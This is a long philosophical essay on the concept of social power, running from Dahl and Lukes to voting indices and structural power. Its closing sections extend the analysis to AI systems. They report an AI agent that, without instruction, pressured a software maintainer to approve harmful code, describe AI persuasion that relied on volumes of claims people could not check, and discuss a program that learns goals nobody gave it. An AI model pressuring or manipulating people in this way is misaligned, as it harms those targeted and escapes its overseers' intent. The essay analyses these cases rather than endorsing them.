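To detect her power today, we have to imagine a change in the weather rather than in her wishes, because she couldn't have had a dry day. The same is true of a godfather whose men, when in a hurry, consult his son because father and son always want the same things. The son's wish leads to a killing, but if he had wanted something else, the men would have gone back to the father and carried out the killing anyway.

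Abizadeh goes further and attributes power to a small business owner who can't move because of family responsibilities. The government keeps taxes low because it fears losing hundreds of other small business owners who can move. The immobile owner's wishes play no part in this, not even as a backup. Abizadeh still credits him with power because what he gets varies with what he wants. If small businesses came to need educated workers, he and the other owners would all prefer higher taxes, and the government would raise them.

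This stretches the idea too far. If only the immobile owner changed his mind, taxes would stay the same. They follow his wishes only if we imagine those wishes changing along with everybody else's, for the same reasons. But people with no power can show the same pattern. Suppose a servant has learned to want whatever his master decides. If the master had decided differently, the servant would have wanted something different, so the outcome always matches the servant's wishes. His position in the household even explains the match, but he has no power over his master's decisions.

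Abizadeh could reply that the servant's wishes come from the master's decision, whereas the owner's come from his own place in the economy. That difference is real, but it shows only that the government hasn't shaped what the owner wants, not that he has any influence over the tax rate. He is what Dowding calls systematically lucky, because he wants the same things as people whom the government is afraid to lose.

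### Power and blame

Calling people lucky is appealing partly because it avoids blaming them for things they didn't do. Abizadeh thinks we can be careful about blame without denying that they have power. He points out that we already hold people responsible for much that they don't choose. We resent a friend who regularly forgets a special occasion, and we are indignant at people who take pleasure in others' pain. In his view, such blame is appropriate if people's attitudes respond to their own judgements about what matters. A godfather may therefore deserve blame for wanting things that get people killed.

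But different kinds of power may call for different responses. Abizadeh suggests that people whose wishes cause harm may be open to social sanctions but not to state coercion, because they made no choice. He suspects that we shouldn't resent someone whose power comes only from sharing other people's preferences, like the immobile owner, though it may be fair to ask that person to help prevent the harm. This last concession fits the view that the immobile owner is merely lucky at least as well as it fits Abizadeh's view that the owner has power.

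Passive power can also be harmless or good. Abizadeh describes a society where people reliably offer their seats to anyone facing physical hardship. Someone on crutches can get a seat without asking, as could anyone else who came to need one. Abizadeh prefers "power" to "privilege" for such cases partly because "privilege" implies a hierarchy, whereas everyone can share this kind of power equally.

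### Questions for doubtful cases

When somebody gets what they want without acting, the following questions help to decide whether they have power over the result.

1. Would the result change if this person's wishes changed and nobody else's did? An ordinary change of plan may provide the answer. For example, if Ana decides in January that she wants quieter Saturdays and Ben stops signing up when he hears, he was probably responding to her wishes before. But if head office cut weekend pay in the same month, his stopping tells us very little.
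2. If the result would not change, could the person have secured it against an obstacle? The farmer could have done so on a dry day. Someone who could neither change the result nor protect it has only benefited from it.
3. If the result would change, through whom? Ana's wishes may reach Ben through a deputy who drops hints about the rota. If the deputy passes on only the wishes he agrees with, some of the power belongs to him.
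4. Why do these people respond? If Ben is afraid of the rota, a right of appeal would weaken Ana's power over him. If he wants to please her, it would make no difference.

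## Assigning power to an institution or to the people in it

Even when Ben's Saturdays depend on what Ana does, she may only be carrying out somebody else's decision. Suppose head office brings in a rule that anyone who turns down a Saturday shift works nights the following month. Ana records the refusals and prints the rota. Ben takes the Saturday shift, as he did when Ana made the same threat herself. It isn't obvious whether Ana, the company or its shareholders changed his options, or whether the power belongs to Ana's position.

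It helps to ask what Ana and the company could each have changed. Ana could try to keep Ben on day shifts by leaving his refusal out of the records, but she can't protect him if her deputy checks the records every Friday and would put it back. If the rule instead lets each manager excuse three people a month, Ana decides whether Ben is one of them, so she has power over him within limits the company sets.

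Hayward and Lukes (2012), in *Nobody to Shoot?*, discuss a similar case from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer threatens to shoot a tractor driver who is about to knock down his house. The driver says he would lose his job if he refused, and that another driver would soon finish the work. His orders came from the bank, which has orders from the East. Lukes thinks that people have power only when they could act otherwise, and that those who can't merely transmit what the structure around them requires.

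The driver could refuse to knock down the house, but he would lose his job and someone else would take his place. He has power over whether he does it himself, but not over whether the house stands. So we might blame him for taking part without believing he could have saved the house. The same is true of Ana when her deputy is checking the records.

We could also follow Dahl and say that the power belongs to Ana's post, meaning the people who hold it in turn, since a post can't decide to excuse anybody. The company can have power over Ben at the same time, because it could repeal the rule or take away the managers' right to make exceptions.

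### When a group is an agent

On most definitions, the company can have power over Ben only if it can want something and act to get it. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an agent needs some representation of how things are, some motivation to make them a certain way, and the capacity to act on both. A group meets these conditions if its members are organised so that it forms reasonably consistent judgements and aims and acts on them. A company can do this through its board, budgets and managers.

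The group's judgements can differ from those of most members. Suppose three directors agree that the company should adopt the Saturday rule if orders will rise and there will be too few volunteers, but not otherwise.

| Director | Will orders rise? | Too few volunteers? | Adopt the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | yes |
| Second | yes | no | no |
| Third | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

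Each director is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. To avoid this, the board could vote on the first two questions and derive the third answer from the results. The company would then adopt a rule that two of its three directors oppose. Someone looking for the people who wanted Ben to face night shifts would find only one director, even though the company adopted the rule by its normal procedure.

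The company still acts only through people, and List and Pettit hold that its attitudes depend entirely on its members and how they are organised. They also think a group can be responsible for a choice if the choice is significant and the group can form judgements about it and control which option it takes. Holding the company responsible doesn't excuse the directors, or Ana if she could have spared Ben.

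An unorganised set of people doesn't meet the conditions for agency. The fifty people queuing for concert tickets may together ensure that Ben misses the concert, but they have no common aim and no procedure for changing course. They could become a group agent by forming a fan club with a committee. A social structure is not a set of people but a lasting pattern of roles, rules, incentives and expectations, such as the practice of letting employers set the rota and the expectation that shops will have stock on Sundays. The pattern affects Ben, but it has no judgements or plans, so it isn't an agent either.

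### Counting votes

Shareholders can act together by voting, but the number of votes each holds is a poor guide to their power. Suppose Carla has 50 votes, Dev has 49 and Ella has 1, and a motion to repeal the Saturday rule needs 51.

| Supporters | Votes | Result | Whose support is necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 50 | fails | – |
| Dev | 49 | fails | – |
| Ella | 1 | fails | – |
| Dev and Ella | 50 | fails | – |
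| Carla and Dev | 99 | passes | Carla, Dev |
| Carla and Ella | 51 | passes | Carla, Ella |
| All three | 100 | passes | Carla |

The Banzhaf index, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, counts for each voter the winning coalitions that would lose without that voter. Carla is necessary to three, Dev to one and Ella to one, so their shares of power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Dev has 49 times as many votes as Ella but the same power on this measure, because either can help Carla win and neither can win without her.

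The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, imagines the voters joining a coalition one at a time. It gives the credit to the voter who brings the total up to the quota. There are six possible orders:

- If Carla joins second or third, she completes the winning coalition. This happens in four orders.
- If Carla joins first, the next person completes it. This is Dev in one order and Ella in the other.

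The shares are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If Carla buys one vote from Dev, she has 51 and can pass anything alone. Ella's share falls to zero on both indices, though she still has the same number of votes.

The two indices make different assumptions about how people vote. The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each shareholder tossed a fair coin. Carla is then decisive with probability 3/4, and Dev and Ella with probability 1/4 each. The shares are these probabilities divided by their sum, 5/4.

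We can obtain the Shapley-Shubik figures by assuming that each of the three shareholders supports a motion with the same probability p, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Ella is decisive if Carla votes for the motion and Dev votes against it, which has probability p(1 − p) and averages 1/6 over all values of p. Carla is decisive unless the other two both vote against, so her probability is 1 − (1 − p)², which averages 2/3. The shareholders are more likely to agree in this model than if they voted by independent coin tosses, because some motions are popular with everyone and others with nobody.

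Critics doubt that either index measures actual power, because real voters have interests, friends and enemies. If Carla refuses to vote with Dev, only Ella's vote can help her, and Dev's 49 votes can't help him pass a motion. If Dev and Ella are married and always vote together, Carla and the couple need each other to pass a motion, but the indices can't show which spouse persuades the other. Defenders such as Felsenthal and Machover treat the indices as measures of the power that the voting rules alone give each voter. Such measures are useful for designing a company's constitution, but much less useful for judging who was responsible for keeping the Saturday rule.

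A measure based on votes also leaves out anybody who affects the result without voting. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) raises a related objection, that if we measure power by participation in decisions and credit everyone who takes part, we will find it widely dispersed wherever we look. A farmer who sells 0.001% of the wheat supply has some part in setting the price, and every voter in a close election has some part in deciding the winner. The two indices avoid part of this problem because they can give a voter zero. But if the chair of the meeting owns no shares and decides which motions reach a vote, both indices give her no power, even if she has kept the Saturday rule off the agenda for years.

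### Who governed New Haven

Social scientists long argued about the same difficulty when they tried to find out who ran American cities. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl examined decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and judged people most influential if they successfully initiated proposals. He found that the most influential people differed from one area to the next, which became known as the pluralist conclusion.

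Dahl was arguing against the view that a single group dominated American politics. The sociologist C. Wright Mills had claimed in 1956 that a small "power elite" made the decisions that shaped ordinary people's lives. *The role of power in social explanation* (Menge, 2018) describes Dahl's objection that nobody could test this claim until Mills specified the people, the issues and the setting. Unlike Dahl, Lukes thinks that success on one issue gives at least some evidence of power on others.

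The New Haven study is good evidence that no group openly won every kind of dispute. It's weaker evidence about who governed the city, because it starts from proposals that somebody made. If residents had wanted something but never dared to propose it, the study would have missed it.

### Keeping issues off the agenda

Bachrach and Baratz made this criticism in 1962. Their 1963 article describes "nondecision-making" as confining decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They illustrate it with Vidich and Bensman's field study of a small town, "Springdale", where school administrators had serious grievances but kept them to themselves. The administrators expected to lose if they spoke up, because rural values dominated the town, it traditionally decided everything unanimously, and few of its leaders were professionals.

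Bachrach and Baratz accept that a nondecision is invisible, but they think researchers can still observe the grievance and the rules and beliefs that stop it from becoming a public issue. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that nobody can observe something that didn't happen. In Springdale, for example, an outsider could talk to the administrators and watch how the town made its decisions.

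But finding an unspoken grievance does not establish that somebody has power over the people who hold it. Bachrach and Baratz themselves say that A has power over B only if they disagree and B complies for fear of losing something more valuable. They imagine a soldier who halts at an armed sentry's order because he believes in obeying sentries. The sentry doesn't exercise power over the soldier, because the threat made no difference. Similarly, an administrator who kept quiet would be responding to power if he feared for his job, but deferring to authority if he did so out of respect for unanimity.

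Suppose some workers at the warehouse want the right to swap Saturdays, but the staff meeting discusses only items that every department supports, so nobody raises it. We could ask the workers privately why they don't, and find out what happened to anyone who raised a similar issue. It also matters who keeps the unanimity rule in place. If Ana defends it to avoid discussing swaps, she is using it to control the agenda. If everyone follows an old custom whose origin nobody remembers, she may benefit from it without controlling it.

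### Air pollution in two Indiana cities

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-politics of Air Pollution* (1971) tried to explain why an issue had not arisen in one place by comparing it with a place where it had. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, both had very dirty air. East Chicago passed a clean-air ordinance in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. US Steel dominated Gary's economy, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson found that US Steel had done little to oppose regulation openly. He concluded that its reputation for power had helped keep the issue from being raised, which would make this a case of passive power.

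The comparison gives some idea of what might have happened in Gary without such a dominant employer, which we couldn't infer from silence alone. But comparing two cities can't isolate one cause. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which Crenson thought had contributed to the delay.

Lukes used the case to argue that power can work against people's interests even when they do not complain. Baldwin objects that Lukes repeatedly assumes there was no trade-off between clean air and jobs. A steelworker who feared that regulation would close the mill might have understood his interests and decided to put up with the smoke.

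This is a strong objection to the claim that the workers misjudged their interests, but not to the claim that US Steel had power over them. If they kept quiet because the company could take away their jobs, its control over their options helps to explain their silence, and the trade-off is part of the evidence for its power.

### Shaping what people want

Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (1974) distinguishes three dimensions of power over others. People may prevail in an open dispute, as in the decisions Dahl studied, or they may keep a dispute off the agenda. In the third, they influence what others want or believe in ways that work against those others' interests. To show this, Lukes reinterpreted existing research, including Crenson's, rather than carrying out a new city study.

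Lukes has to ask what the people affected would have thought if nobody had exercised this power over them, because they may have no grievance. Suppose the company runs a yearly training course that teaches workers to feel ashamed of refusing a weekend shift, and Ben now says he wants to work Saturdays. We could compare him with similar workers who never took the course to find out whether it changed his mind.

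Even a clear result would not show that working Saturdays is against Ben's interests. He may need both the money and time with his children. Lukes admitted in 2005 that he had wrongly treated people as having a unified set of interests. Critics have also called it arrogant to tell people that their "real" interests differ from what they say they want.

Baldwin follows Dahl in defining power and interests separately. We can then say that the company changed what Ben wants and ask afterwards whether this harmed him. Baldwin thinks Lukes still mistakenly ties the two together, because Lukes's 2005 definition requires power to benefit its holder. That makes it difficult to describe Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, or parents who bankrupt themselves to send their children to college. Separate definitions are clearer here, and they still let us say everything Lukes wants to say about harm.

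### Whether Dahl's critics refuted his concept

Baldwin thinks many accounts of this debate are wrong to treat Dahl's concept of power as one-dimensional and to credit his critics with adding the second and third dimensions. Dahl used six practical measures of influence in *Who Governs?*. In their 1962 article, Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of these, the ability to initiate or veto proposals, and they didn't cite Dahl's 1957 article on the concept of power. Baldwin also points out that Dahl discussed agenda control in a 1953 book and once showed how to derive about 14,000 types of influence.

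Dahl's formula can represent agenda control because x does not have to be a vote or a public decision. Suppose a school administrator would keep quiet with probability 0.4 if the town's leaders did nothing, but with probability 0.9 if they warned him. If x is his keeping quiet, then M is 0.5, as it was for Ana's requests. The formula is less suited to cases where the administrator keeps quiet without a warning, but Dahl revised his definition in 1976 to refer to A's preferences, partly to deal with such anticipated reactions.

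Lukes replied in 2015 that the 1957 concept was broad enough to cover all three dimensions but wasn't the one that had guided the research in New Haven. Baldwin answers that a definition doesn't have to guide research, since people can get their questions elsewhere. Baldwin seems to be right that the critics did not refute the concept, but his defence doesn't extend to the pluralist conclusion. If Dahl's measures missed some of the ways people kept issues from arising, his findings about New Haven may be incomplete even though his definition of power would have covered those ways.

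### Power that depends on third parties

Someone who appears to hold power may depend for it on people outside the relationship. Tanabe's *Social Power and Education* (1998) uses Thomas Wartenberg's theory to explain how grades give teachers power over students. A teacher may never threaten anybody, but students speak in turn because they know she grades their participation. Her grades matter partly because university admissions staff use them to select applicants. She can therefore affect which universities a student can attend, although she has no direct say over admissions.

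If universities replaced grades with an entrance exam, the teacher would lose this power even if nothing changed in her classroom. She might keep another kind of influence. Tanabe points out that a student who comes to think of himself as "only a 'C' student" may never apply to a prestigious university. That effect depends on the student accepting her judgement, and it can occur even if no admissions officer sees it.

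The teacher holds power over her students even though it depends on the admissions staff's cooperation. When she changes a grade, the student's prospects change, and the staff may not know her name. But if the staff at one university stopped trusting her school's grades, students who hoped to go there would have less reason to please her.

Ana depends on third parties in the same way. Menge notes that when a manager fires someone, human resources has to stop paying him, security has to keep him out and the IT department has to close his account. Wartenberg calls the people on whom a power relation depends a "social alignment". He thinks of them as people who keep responding to one another, not as parts of a machine that waits for someone to switch it on. This limits how Ana can use her power over Ben, because if her demands demoralise her staff and productivity falls, her superiors may take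 some of her responsibilities away.

### Whether structures have power

Clarissa Hayward thinks we should sometimes describe these wider arrangements as having power, even if no agent directs them. Her main example, in her dialogue with Lukes, is housing in American cities. From the 1930s to the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages on nearly a third of new housing, but less than 2% of those mortgages went to African Americans. The agency encouraged racial segregation by guaranteeing loans to white buyers in racially exclusive neighbourhoods. It had officials and policies, and was clearly exercising power.

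By 2008 no government agency discriminated in this way, but the effects continued. Many white families owned valuable homes in suburbs that controlled their own taxes and land use. Homeowners wanted to protect their property values, and local officials who allowed cheap flats risked losing their votes. The people who needed the flats couldn't vote there because they couldn't afford to live there. Each family might want good schools and low taxes without intending to keep anyone out.

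In Hayward and Lukes, Hayward argues that the study of power should cover structural constraints because people created them and can change them. She says it doesn't matter that structures leave people some choice. A discriminating landlord's victims may find a home elsewhere, but nobody concludes that he has no power over them. She worries that if we talk about power only where we can blame someone, comfortable people will say that an unjust pattern is nobody's problem because nobody caused it. In *On power and responsibility*, Hayward (2006) proposes judging power relations by how far the people they affect can help reshape them.

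Lukes replies that we can criticise a structure without calling it powerful. He wants to reserve "power" for agents because we need to know who could have acted differently. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld explained the slow federal response by saying that the Constitution made state and local officials the first responders. A sheriff in Michigan sent help despite his governor's plea to wait for a formal request. Lukes uses the contrast to show that people disagree about how much choice constraints leave, and that powerful people may blame the system to escape responsibility.

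Both sides of the dispute accept that people can share political responsibility for changing a situation that none of them is to blame for. Lukes adds that politicians who could help to change the housing market are powerful even if they didn't create it. But his claim that people are powerful *because* they are responsible gets the order of explanation wrong. Being answerable for an outcome doesn't guarantee that one could have changed it. Lukes himself says that someone can be legally responsible for a bankruptcy they had no part in causing.

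Lukes has the better case about how to use the word "power". A structure can't want an outcome or decide which options to give Ben, so it doesn't have power over him on any account that requires wants, intentions or control. If we used "power" for anything that affects people's options, we would also have to say that the flood had power over New Orleans. It is clearer to say that structures constrain people and help determine who has power over whom.

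Hayward is still right that a list of powerful agents would leave out much of what explains the housing market. Suppose every warehouse in Ben's region opens on Saturdays because customers expect Sunday deliveries, and any company that closed would lose its contracts and go out of business. A law covering all the companies could give their workers free weekends, so a search for who has power over Ben's weekends should include the legislature.

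### How much power can explain

Bertrand Russell hoped that power would be the fundamental concept of social science, as energy is in physics. Menge doubts that power can explain so much. Peter Morriss had already argued that power can't explain anything, because saying that opium has the power to induce sleep doesn't tell us how it does so. Menge thinks this goes too far, since the power must have some basis, which can help explain the effect. But he doubts that the bases of different people's power have enough in common to support a general theory.

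Power could play the role Russell wanted only if its basis worked in much the same way across many settings. Menge imagines a manager whose staff work overtime because she can fire them. Her colleagues carry out the firings only because they adore her and hate to see her sad. She has power over her staff, but it would disappear if she became less lovable, and it doesn't explain why employees elsewhere work overtime.

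Menge considers three more general bases and finds problems with each.

- **Physical force** works without much social support only for small results. A robber with a gun can get a wallet, but if she forces her victim to sign over his house, she needs courts and officials to treat her as its owner.
- **Resources** differ in their use. What deters a nuclear attack may do nothing to change another country's trade policy. Having reliable access to a resource also depends on other people leaving it alone, so it already presupposes some social power.
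- **Acceptance** may not last. If the powerful have to keep shaping people's beliefs to secure their obedience, we still need to explain how they are able to do that. If people obey because they have good reasons to, as in an employee-owned company that elects a manager, they may stop when their reasons change or when they find better jobs.

Menge admits that this does not rule out a general theory, since some combination of these factors might be more stable. He also allows for narrower theories of particular kinds of society. His argument is therefore compatible with saying that Ana has power over Ben and with explaining that power by the rota, the payroll office and the shortage of other jobs. But it counts against assuming that another manager with the same title could also get her workers to come in 70% of the time. At a warehouse where a union controls the rota, they might come in no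 more than the 20% of the time they would have come anyway.

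## Deciding whether an AI system or its operator holds the power

Ana can lose control of the rota to software, just as she can to a union. Suppose the company buys a scheduling program that comes in three versions.

- The **rule program** applies the rule Ana used to apply by hand: anyone who turns down a Saturday shift works nights the following month.
- The **advice program** proposes a rota every Thursday, and Ana can change it before the workers see it.
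- The **learning program** works out its own way of filling shifts from years of attendance records. It issues a new rota every few minutes as orders come in, and nobody has time to check one before the next replaces it.

In all three cases, Ben turns down a Saturday shift and ends up on nights. With the rule program, whoever can change the rule has power over him. The program has no more power than the paper on which Ana used to print the rota. If head office wrote the rule and locked the settings, head office has the power that Ana used to have.

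With the advice program, who holds the power depends on what Ana can do in practice. If the rota covers 300 workers and she has an hour to review it, she has 12 seconds for each. She could take Ben or any other worker off nights if they rang her, so she has power over each worker's shifts, but very little over how the program treats the staff as a whole. The company can't measure her power by counting how often she accepts the program's proposals, because she might accept 99% of them whether she agrees with them or doesn't look. It would learn more by slipping an obviously bad shift into the list and seeing whether she catches it.

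The learning program is the hardest case. The company can switch it off, so the company has power over whether Ben's shifts depend on it. But nobody at the company chose to put Ben on nights, and nobody could have noticed the assignment in time to stop it.

### How software extends people's power

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar gives an account of power that covers AI systems. On this account, A can exercise power over B by affecting B's interests, options, or beliefs and desires. If Alice wants Bob's company secrets, she can threaten to have his arm broken, which changes his options, or show him evidence that sharing them would benefit society, which changes his beliefs and desires. Breaking his arm for no further purpose is also an exercise of power, because it affects his interests. The account is therefore broader than Dahl's formula, which Lazar also draws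 on, since a broken arm needn't change anything Bob decides to do.

Lazar measures power by its degree (how large and reliable the effects are), its scope (how much of B's life they reach) and its concentration (how many people are subject to the same holder). Software can increase all three. When Ana made her threat in person, Ben could ignore it if he thought she was probably bluffing. The rule program's penalty is no harsher, but it follows every refusal, so he goes to work. Lazar gives the example of a leased car that stops working as soon as the driver misses a payment.

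Scope grows if the program also sets Ben's breaks and holidays, and concentration grows if the supplier sells it to forty warehouses, because one person choosing a setting can then affect thousands of workers. Lazar makes this point about concentration using a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Its maker can influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions by choosing one understanding of fairness over another.

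In all these cases, people hold the power and software extends it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise notes that AI can change power relations among people and institutions without acting independently.

### When a system has power itself

Lazar also thinks that some systems have power of their own. In his view, A very likely has power over B if

1. A can substantially affect B,
2. A has the ability to do otherwise, and
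3. no other agent effectively controls A.

The learning program clearly has a substantial effect on Ben, but it is less clear what it would mean for software to be able to do otherwise. It isn't enough that a different result was possible. If the company assigned night shifts by drawing numbered balls from a drum, another ball could have come out, and no agent would control which one did, but the drum would have no power over Ben. It also isn't enough that a different input would have produced a different output, because even the rule program would have left Ben on days if he had accepted the shift.

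List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, suggests a stricter reading. When we explain what an agent did, we assume that it had several options, evaluated them against a goal and chose one on that basis. If this explains a system's behaviour well, List takes it as evidence that the system really had those options. He also requires that the system's goals and beliefs make a difference to what it does. The drum fails because it has no goal that could explain the draw. The learning program may pass if it compares thousands of rotas and picks the one with the best predicted attendance, since it would have picked a different one if its goal had been fairness.

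For List, a program can have the ability to do otherwise even though its code may fix its output completely. A person's brain might be deterministic too, and we would still explain her vote by saying that she preferred one party to another. But this reading makes the ability to do otherwise fairly common, because a route planner also compares routes and picks the shortest. So whether a system passes Lazar's test depends mostly on his condition about control.

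That condition is too strict if it means that a controlled agent never has power. A prison governor can cancel any order a guard gives, but the guard still has power over the prisoners. Lazar presents his conditions as a rough guide to when A has power, which allows for exceptions like the guard. But he also says that if designers or operators effectively control a system, "they are the ones with power", which suggests that the system and the people controlling it can't both have power. The prison example shows that both can, as long as the governor leaves some choices to the guard.

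We can therefore ask which choices the company leaves to the program. The company decides whether to run the program and what it should aim at. If the program has any power, it is over which workers get night shifts. The company and the program can both hold power, because they would hold it over different matters. The supplier may hold power too, for example if only its engineers can change how the program learns.

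Even if the program has power, the company is still responsible for what the program does, because the company chose to run software it couldn't check and could switch it off at any time. If managers could escape blame by making their software harder to supervise, they would have a good reason to do so.

### What each definition requires of a machine

Dahl's formula can be applied to things without minds. If Ben works 90% of the Saturdays that the learning program gives him and 20% of the others, the program's M is 0.7. A traffic light would score even higher, since nearly all drivers stop when it is red and hardly any stop when it is green, yet nobody thinks that the light has power over the drivers. A high M shows that a device affects what people do, but someone or something else may hold the power.

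In Goldman's version of the outcome account, power depends on what would happen if the holder wanted something else. The nearest equivalent test for a program is to change its goal and see whether Ben's Saturdays change. They probably would. But if the company sets the goal, this shows only that the company has power over Ben. The program is then like the servant who wants whatever his master decides.

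The result is different if the program has learned a goal that nobody gave it. Suppose the company told it to fill shifts cheaply, and it has learned to favour giving Saturday shifts to people who never complain. Nobody at the company wanted this or knows about it. Whether Ben works on Saturdays now depends on a goal in the program that doesn't simply reflect the company's wishes, which is a much better reason to say the program has power over him.

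On an options account, a program holds power over Ben if it controls what he can do. The rule program penalises him for refusing, but it can't decide to spare him. The learning program can, at least in List's sense. Software can also remove options without penalising anyone. If workers used to swap shifts by asking Ana, and the new app has no button for swaps, they can no longer swap. The designer removed that option, perhaps without thinking about it, and the program can't restore it. Balzer and Dowding would require more than control, because their definitions refer to intentional or deliberate changes.

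Intention accounts, such as those of Russell, Wrong and Forst, are the most demanding, because under them the learning program can exercise power only if it has intentions or something that can stand in for them.

### Whether current systems have intentions

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) attributes agency to an AI system to the extent that it adapts its actions as if it had beliefs and goals. If this standard replaced actual intention, Russell's definition could cover the effects that a system acts as if it were aiming at, without anyone having to decide whether it has a mind.

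Some evidence suggests that this works for language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that attributing beliefs to early models wasn't especially useful, but that highly capable models behave coherently enough for such attributions to predict what they do. A sceptic could accept this result and still deny that the models believe anything.

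*AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes the stronger claim that many philosophical theories imply that language agents have beliefs and desires. Language agents are systems that use a language model to pursue goals and store their plans and memories in ordinary sentences. Some philosophers, for example, think that having a belief involves storing a sentence in a "language of thought", and in a language agent that language is English. Theories that require an inner organisation like a human's may imply otherwise.

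The main argument on the other side concerns meaning. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model's output has meaning only for the people who read it, just as a thermometer's reading of 22°C tells us the temperature but means nothing to the thermometer. The model calculates how likely each possible next word or part of a word is, then draws one according to those probabilities. In his view, this isn't choosing, because the model doesn't commit itself to what it produces or recognise it as its own action. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) adds that speakers need specific intentions to settle what their ambiguous words refer to, so a general intention to take part in a language, which some philosophers think a model might have, wouldn't be enough. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the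 subject, finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

Even if a system has goals, it may be hard to tell what they are. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or a mate, and work out from its behaviour what it believes. With a language model, we are often unsure of both. The learning program raises the same problem, because the rota would look the same whether it put Ben on nights to discourage refusals or because it predicted that he was more likely to turn up then.

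Keshet's argument is mainly about moral responsibility, which power doesn't require. A four-year-old king whose courtiers dismiss any servant he points at has power over his servants, though nobody would hold him responsible for the dismissals. Lazar also distinguishes the conditions for having power from those for being a moral agent. But Keshet's claim about choosing does bear on Lazar's second condition. He is right that randomness isn't choice, but a system that uses randomness may still choose, because it may also compare several plans before acting. Keshet replies that such systems pick plans by likelihood or by a score, without recognising reasons. List would say that describing a system's mechanism doesn't rule out also describing it in terms of goals.

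More data won't settle this dispute, because the two sides can agree on everything a system does. Some questions about power can be answered without settling it. If the union blocks the learning program's first way of filling Saturdays, we can predict whether the program will find another just by knowing that it behaves as if filling them were its goal. But a tribunal that has to decide whether anyone *meant* to punish Ben needs to know more than how the program behaves.

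### Changing minds without changing options

Some of the best recent evidence on what AI can get people to do comes from studies of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human or AI. Other participants chatted about a non-political topic for comparison.

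The AI systems changed people's opinions more than every group of human persuaders did. They beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 percentage points, the best performers in an online persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching from the same AI didn't significantly improve their results. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person.

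This suggests that the AI won largely through the amount of information it delivered. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner gave them false information.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6p.

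The effects on opinion mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

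Whether this is power depends on the definition. On an outcome account, the AI had power because it affected what people thought and gave. But it didn't change their options, since they could keep the whole pound whatever it wrote. It also didn't *control* what they believed, because they could end the conversation after two exchanges and had months afterwards to hear from other people. Their difficulty in spotting false claims is more worrying, because someone who can't recognise falsehoods depends more on whoever supplies the information.

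Short-lived influence can still matter when a decision is hard to reverse. A donor who feels differently five months later doesn't get the money back, and a voter can't change a vote already cast. Lazar also points out that a tiny effect on each person can amount to considerable power over a group. Suppose 60,000 people vote in an evenly divided town, and a persuasive chatbot gets 300 of them, or one in 200, to switch to the same side. That side wins by 600 votes. Whoever controls the chatbot has a great deal of power over the result, despite having very little over any one voter.

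In the experiments, the researchers chose the position the AI would defend and how it should argue, and left the AI to find the claims. So most of the power belonged to the people giving the instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that in practice power could go to users who can afford the best systems, or to the companies that supply them. Even if both sides had equal access, a supplier could favour one of them, for example by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

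When a chatbot refuses a type of request because its developer has told it to, the developer is using it to control what users can do. Lazar is therefore too quick to call it "pretty clear" that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude themselves exercise power over their users. The case for the chatbot's own power is stronger when it decides what to emphasise in an answer that nobody at the company will read, but users who can easily ask someone else are not very dependent on it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further than Lazar and treats AI as a centre of power alongside the state, enterprises and the people. AI systems have different operators and often work for rivals, so we would need evidence that they act together before counting them as one holder of power.

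### What a failed attempt shows

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a security test in which an AI agent pressured the maintainer of a public software project to approve harmful code. The agent had not been instructed to do this, and the maintainer refused.

The agent didn't get its way on that occasion, but one refusal doesn't prove that it could never succeed, since Ben also refuses Ana on three Saturdays in ten. We would need to know how other maintainers respond to similar pressure, and a handful of incidents isn't enough to establish that. AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, which is a good reason for precautions but not evidence of a particular success rate.

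The attempt is better evidence of the agent's goals than of its power. The agent kept trying to reach a result by influencing a person, and explaining its behaviour in terms of goals predicts this sort of thing well. But AISI is unsure when, if at all, the agent registered that it was dealing with real people. It may have been like someone who bullies other players in an online game because he thinks the computer controls them. If he wins, he exercises power by Russell's definition, because he produces an effect he intended, but he may not by Wrong's definition, because he didn't intend to affect *people*.

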